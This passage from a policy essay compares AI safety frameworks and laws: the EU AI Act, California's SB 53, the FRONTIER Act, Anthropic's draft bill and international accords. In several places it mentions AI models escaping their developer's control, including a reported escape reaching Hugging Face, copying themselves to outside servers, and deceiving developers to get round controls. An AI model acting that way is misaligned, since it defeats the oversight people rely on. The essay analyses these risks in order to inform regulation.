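Mengesha attributes the gap partly to incentives. Preparation benefits everyone, but the company that prepares bears the cost, and publishing a plan limits its freedom to bargain later. Uncertainty makes the problem worse. In experimental games about climate change, players contribute to a common fund to avoid a disaster. When they don't know how much is enough, cooperation collapses, even among players who want it to succeed. Games with small stakes are only a rough guide to how large companies behave, but AI developers do disagree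 about where the dangerous thresholds lie.

The paper's remedy is a public register of response plans. An independent panel would write a set of emergency scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority running the register would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. A company with a good plan might get lighter regulation or access to public computing power, and one that failed to act as promised could forfeit a bond.

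This borrows sensibly from the methods for decisions under deep uncertainty, because companies can say what they would do about a disaster without agreeing on how likely it is. The bond is the hardest part to make work, because somebody would have to decide, perhaps during a crisis, whether an ambiguous event had met the trigger. Anthropic's difficulty with its own thresholds suggests that this could take a long time. Even without bonds, companies could learn whether they all expected someone else to act first.

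### Are the frameworks "fantasy documents"?

The sociologist Lee Clarke is harsher about plans for disasters that nobody has experienced. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), he studied plans for huge oil spills, nuclear accidents and nuclear war, and called many of them "fantasy documents". Planners had no relevant experience, so they extrapolated from something familiar. Oil companies, for instance, based their plans for enormous spills on small ones that crews could clean up, although no crew had ever cleaned up an enormous one. Clarke argued that such plans served mainly to persuade the public, regulators and the organizations themselves that the danger was under control.

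The oil industry had a detailed plan for a large spill in Prince William Sound, Alaska, when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground there in 1989. The plan called for a barge to bring equipment to the ship within five hours, but the barge was out of service and took more than 12. Crews recovered only a small part of the oil.

Some features of AI safety frameworks do not fit Clarke's description. The filters against biological weapons run every day, and attackers test them constantly. OpenAI gave up training time. Anthropic raised its own risk rating, admitted a long failure in its filters, and acknowledges in its policy that it cannot guarantee safety at the higher thresholds. A company that wanted only to reassure people would have little reason to publish any of this.

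This criticism applies more strongly to the companies' promises about catastrophe. Anthropic had pledged to stop, but removed the pledge before it had to act on it. OpenAI had a framework in July 2026 but failed to act on its own early warnings. A promise to keep control of a system more capable than its supervisors also rests on experience with weaker systems, much as the oil companies' plans rested on experience with small spills.

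The companies' defence of flexible rules is a fair answer to people who want every safeguard fixed years in advance, but it doesn't justify leaving an emergency plan untested, since a company can rehearse a plan this month and change it the next. A company could run an unannounced drill in which it tells staff that a model has copied itself to an outside server, then time how long they take to find someone with the authority to shut the system down. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for checking serious alarms would be a good standard for such a drill.

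## Have governments taken up these lessons?

AI companies can rewrite their safety frameworks whenever they like, so a lasting commitment has to be required by law. The European Union and several American states have passed such laws. The US Congress is considering many bills but has not agreed on any. The table compares the main laws and proposals on four points from the study of risk.

| Law or proposal | Who must prove what | What lets the government act | How the rule can change | Who can check |
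|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** (in force) | Developers must show that they have assessed and reduced large-scale risks | A breach of the rules, or a serious risk | The European Commission can adjust which models it covers, but most changes need new legislation | EU officials and experts they appoint |
| **California's SB 53** (in force) | Developers must publish a safety plan and follow it | A breach of the plan or of the reporting rules | A state agency recommends updates each year, and legislators decide | Whistleblowers, and anyone who reads what companies publish |
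| **FRONTIER Act** (bill in the US House) | The largest developers must satisfy a licensed verifier | An imminent catastrophic risk, in the commerce secretary's judgement | The Commerce Department can write detailed rules | Verifiers with full access |
| **Senate negotiators' plan** (no published text) | Developers must show reasonable care | A judgement that a model is unsafe | Undecided | In dispute |
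| **Anthropic's draft bill** (never introduced) | The government must convince a judge that a model is dangerous | A foreseeable, near-term risk above a fixed size | Only Congress can tighten it | Registered evaluators, whom the developer may pay |
| **White House accord** (voluntary) | Companies owe the government no proof | Nothing | Companies agree on standards among themselves | An outside auditor, but the text does not say who chooses it |

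### Europe's new powers

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. It places extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains as large-scale harm from causes such as biological incidents, cyberattacks or loss of control. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

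Most of these developers follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, according to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta has not signed. The code requires a safety framework much like the ones the leading companies already had, and each company sets and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk. Developers therefore bear the burden of proof but also have a large say in how much they must prove.

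On 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties. Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026) describes the enforcement steps. The office can demand documents, then test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It can order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. The Commission can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, which for Google's parent company would exceed €9 billion.

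Officials can use the first of these powers without any evidence of danger, because refusing to hand over documents is itself an offence. Casper and colleagues recommended this kind of process rule as an answer to the evidence dilemma.

The office may not have enough people to use its powers well. In July it had 145 staff, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission had asked for 38 more staff. Chloé Touzet of the research organization SaferAI told Soares that the office should focus on the few developers with the most capable models. She also warned against neglecting biological risks or loss of control just because there had been no visible "warning shot".

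The European Commission describes informal talks with companies as its "first tool of choice". Talks can produce changes faster than a lawsuit, and the Commission can make a company's promises legally binding. But companies may offer little if they doubt they will ever be fined. A fine would also cause political friction. When the Commission announced an €890 million penalty against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies.

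The EU has already revised the AI Act once. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI until December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The same revision banned AI systems that make sexually explicit images of people without their consent, according to the European Commission's announcement. The delay gave officials and companies time to finish technical standards, and the ban dealt with a harm that had already happened. Neither change shows how quickly the EU could tighten its rules before a harm occurs.

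### Laws in the American states

California passed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after Governor Newsom vetoed the stricter SB 1047. SB 53 covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and release a report with each new model. The law also protects whistleblowers, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

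SB 53 does not require a developer to show that its model is safe or to let outsiders test it, and a developer could comply by promising very little. But the law makes it harder to drop a safety promise quietly, because developers must publish any significant change to their frameworks and explain the reasons.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's emergency office, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But a model's escape from its developer's control counts as an incident only if someone is hurt, or if the model deceived its developer in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. An escape like the one that reached Hugging Face could therefore go unreported, although airlines learned much of what they know about safety from such close calls. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline, and Illinois also has a frontier AI law.

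The Trump administration has tried to stop states from going further. In December 2025, the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Two months later, the White House told Utah's senators that a bill much like California's was "unfixable", and the bill died. Its author, Doug Fiefia, a Republican, later won a seat in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In May 2026, Colorado weakened its own law by replacing a broad AI act with one based mainly on notices to consumers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

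Industry groups want one national standard because conflicting state rules are expensive to follow, especially for small businesses. This argument is stronger for ordinary AI products than for frontier models, because SB 53 and the Utah bill placed their heaviest duties on companies earning at least $500 million a year. Different state laws also let legislators compare their results. In Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026), Fiefia objects to a proposed three-year freeze on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

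### The bills in Congress

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. Of the American proposals, it comes closest to the way governments supervise older hazardous industries. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly independent audit, and the largest would also have to hire a government-licensed verification organization. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, states that verifiers could see unredacted records at any time. METR now gets such access only when a company grants it.

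A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. An initial order would lapse after about 45 days. A final one would usually last up to 90 days and could be renewed, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*. Ignoring an order could cost a company up to $10 million a day.

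The bill is also better than California's law at collecting early warnings. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that developers would have to report three kinds of incident even if nobody was harmed: unauthorized access to a model's weights, a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, and loss of control.

The FRONTIER Act has not left committee. In November, Trahan outlined a new version that would let states keep stricter laws and would require audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The Russian newspaper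 Vedomosti reported that Obernolte hoped to get an AI bill from the summer passed before the new Congress meets on 3 January. Any bill not passed by then lapses and must be reintroduced.

Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar have discussed giving AI developers a duty of care. Under the plan described in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophe. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge that decision in court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could also ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps.

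One advantage of a duty of care is that it can become stricter without a new law, because what counts as reasonable changes as safety methods improve. But courts often judge reasonable care partly by what other companies do, which is a poor guide if the whole industry is unprepared for a new kind of accident. The negotiators in the bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety have not published any text. Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) reported in late September that the talks had stalled, and by November Cruz was hoping for agreement in the next Congress.

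Democrats won large majorities in both chambers of Congress in November, so stronger bills now have a better chance of passing. But AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that there was no clear consensus about what a law should contain. Trump can also veto any bill Congress passes.

### A threshold for a harm that has never occurred

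Anthropic had been circulating a bill of its own, which Politico published on 16 October. The bill would require safety plans, incident reports and regular outside evaluation. The government could stop a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. That risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

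Under Anthropic's draft bill, only the Commerce Department could block a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge first. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the judge would owe no deference to the department or to the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft does not mention the harm that might result from not blocking it.

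Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) observes that no publicly reported AI incident has done damage on this scale. The threshold concerns what a model might do, so the government would not have to wait for a first disaster before acting. But it would have to use test results, expert opinion and smaller incidents to convince a judge that something without precedent was about to happen.

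A test of foreseeable and imminent danger favours action against likely harms over action against enormous but unlikely ones. Suppose officials think one model has a 1% chance of helping to cause a pandemic that kills a million people, an expected toll of 10,000 deaths. Another model has a 90% chance of causing an accident that kills 60, an expected toll of 54. Both possible harms exceed the threshold, but a judge who applied this test would find it much easier to block the second model.

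If wrongly blocking a model would cost $2 billion and wrongly allowing it would cost $100 billion, the formula for deciding when a restriction is worthwhile implies that the government should block the model once the probability of harm exceeds 2/(2 + 100), or about 2%. A judge who asked whether harm was more likely than not would instead require a probability above 50%.

Requiring imminent danger can also keep governments from acting on early warnings. Biologists warned about mirror bacteria at least ten years before they expected anyone to be able to make them, so a government with only this kind of power could not have acted on the warning. The US House's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the same weakness, since it requires an imminent risk, defined as "present or impending". Its main advantage is that the secretary could suspend a model first and defend the decision in court afterwards.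 This matters because nobody can recall a model once thieves have copied its weights, whereas a court can still lift a mistaken suspension.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the company's draft bill in a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and that the law should guard against its abuse. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who considers the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, concedes in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* that limits on emergency powers might make sense to someone who fears that a president would use them against a company he disliked. Quick court review after a short suspension would address this serious concern without leaving a dangerous model running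 in the meantime.

Cimino also said that the threshold came directly from California law. In that law, it mainly determines which dangers a company must plan for and report, and it is reasonable to limit that paperwork to very large harms. Anthropic's draft would make the same figure a condition for stopping a model, where a high threshold can do much more damage.

Mowshowitz correctly objects that the Hugging Face break-in did far too little damage to reach the draft's threshold for blocking a model. But as Cimino had already pointed out in a statement, the draft would also require developers to report any model that broke containment and gained access to outside systems, so the government would at least have learned of the break-in.

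The draft is also weak because it would be hard to improve. It would override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and it would not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Evaluators would not need a licence, and Bullock expects them to compete by offering cheap, undemanding audits.

Anthropic has promised to revise its draft AI safety bill's wording on state laws, reconsider the threshold and propose requirements for evaluators, as Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Others thought the draft went too far. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said it would apply to much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups, according to ixbt.com's *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026).

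### Self-regulation and the race with China

Trump rejected Amodei's call to slow frontier AI development. According to the newsletter writer Alberto Romero, he answered that "whoever wins AI wins". On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies instead signed a voluntary accord. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) lists the accord's four measures: internal controls, a team to check that they work, an external auditor, and a board committee to make sure problems are fixed.

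Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it contains no penalties. Elon Musk, who signed it, compared the arrangement to "grading each other's homework" but said this was better than companies assessing only themselves, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026). The law professor Kimberlee Weatherall objected that companies could "define what counts as safety", as MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026) reports. The accord's best feature may be its acknowledgement that turning the four measures into law could make sense.

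The fear of losing to China is the strongest reason to refuse a slowdown. If American companies stopped and Chinese ones did not, China might gain a military advantage, and the most powerful models might belong to developers that American regulators cannot reach. The risk depends on the size of the American lead, and Romero thinks China is far enough behind for the United States to slow down safely. The administration's chip policy is also hard to reconcile with its warnings. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 it had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. Competition with China is a much weaker argument against incident reports and audits, which need not slow a company down much.

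China called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook". The *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, described it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and keep China out of global governance. Chinese officials have some reason to fear that others will write the rules without them, because Amodei wants democracies to agree on standards before they approach China. But officials can object to being left out without opposing rules altogether, and their objection could be a reason to include China earlier.

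Many campaigners think even the stricter bills require too little. In September, 20 organizations, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, sent the Senate a letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They demanded that the government, rather than companies, set binding safety standards, that independent audits be mandatory, and that states stay free to go further. Audits would be easier to introduce quickly than standards, because nobody yet knows which tests would show that a model is safe.

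Some proposals follow the strong precautionary principle. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026), Aguirre, the head of the Future of Life Institute, calls for licences that companies could get only by guaranteeing, before development and again before release, that a system is safe and controllable. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress had created an agency to protect the public (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). These measures would address harms that come without warning, which the narrower emergency powers might miss. But they would also delay the benefits of AI, and no developer can honestly guarantee the behaviour of a system more capable than any it has tested.

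### International declarations and talks

AI dominated the opening of the UN General Assembly in September 2026. Finland and Norway led 22 countries in declaring that AI must stay under human control, and Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted a single set of global standards. Trump and Argentina's president, Javier Milei, rejected any regulation before harm occurs.

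On 23 November, Guterres went further and asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A secretary-general cannot compel them, and the United States has already rejected an international scheme.

Smaller groups can agree more quickly, but they often agree on less. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the text has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not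 sign.

The United States and China have also begun to talk directly about AI. After a summit in September, the US government announced a regular dialogue and a channel for discussing incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). When Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement from the talks included this promise.

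The incident channel may be the most useful of these steps, because two rivals can warn each other about an escaped model without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is. It will help only if companies promptly tell their own governments about such escapes. A promise about military decisions is much harder to rely on, since neither country has said how the other could check it.

### Where governments have acted

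Governments have made the most progress on outside checking. European officials can now demand documents and test models. Most of the American proposals include some form of independent evaluation, but companies in the United States can still largely decide what outsiders see.

Governments have shifted part of the burden of proof to developers. Developers in Europe and California must explain how they manage the risks of their most advanced models, but they do not need government approval to release them.

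Governments have done least about evidence and revision. The emergency powers in the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft apply only when a danger is already close, and none of the laws and proposals in the table specifies which test results or small accidents should lead to stricter rules. London's flood planners, by contrast, decided years ahead how many barrier closures would be too many.
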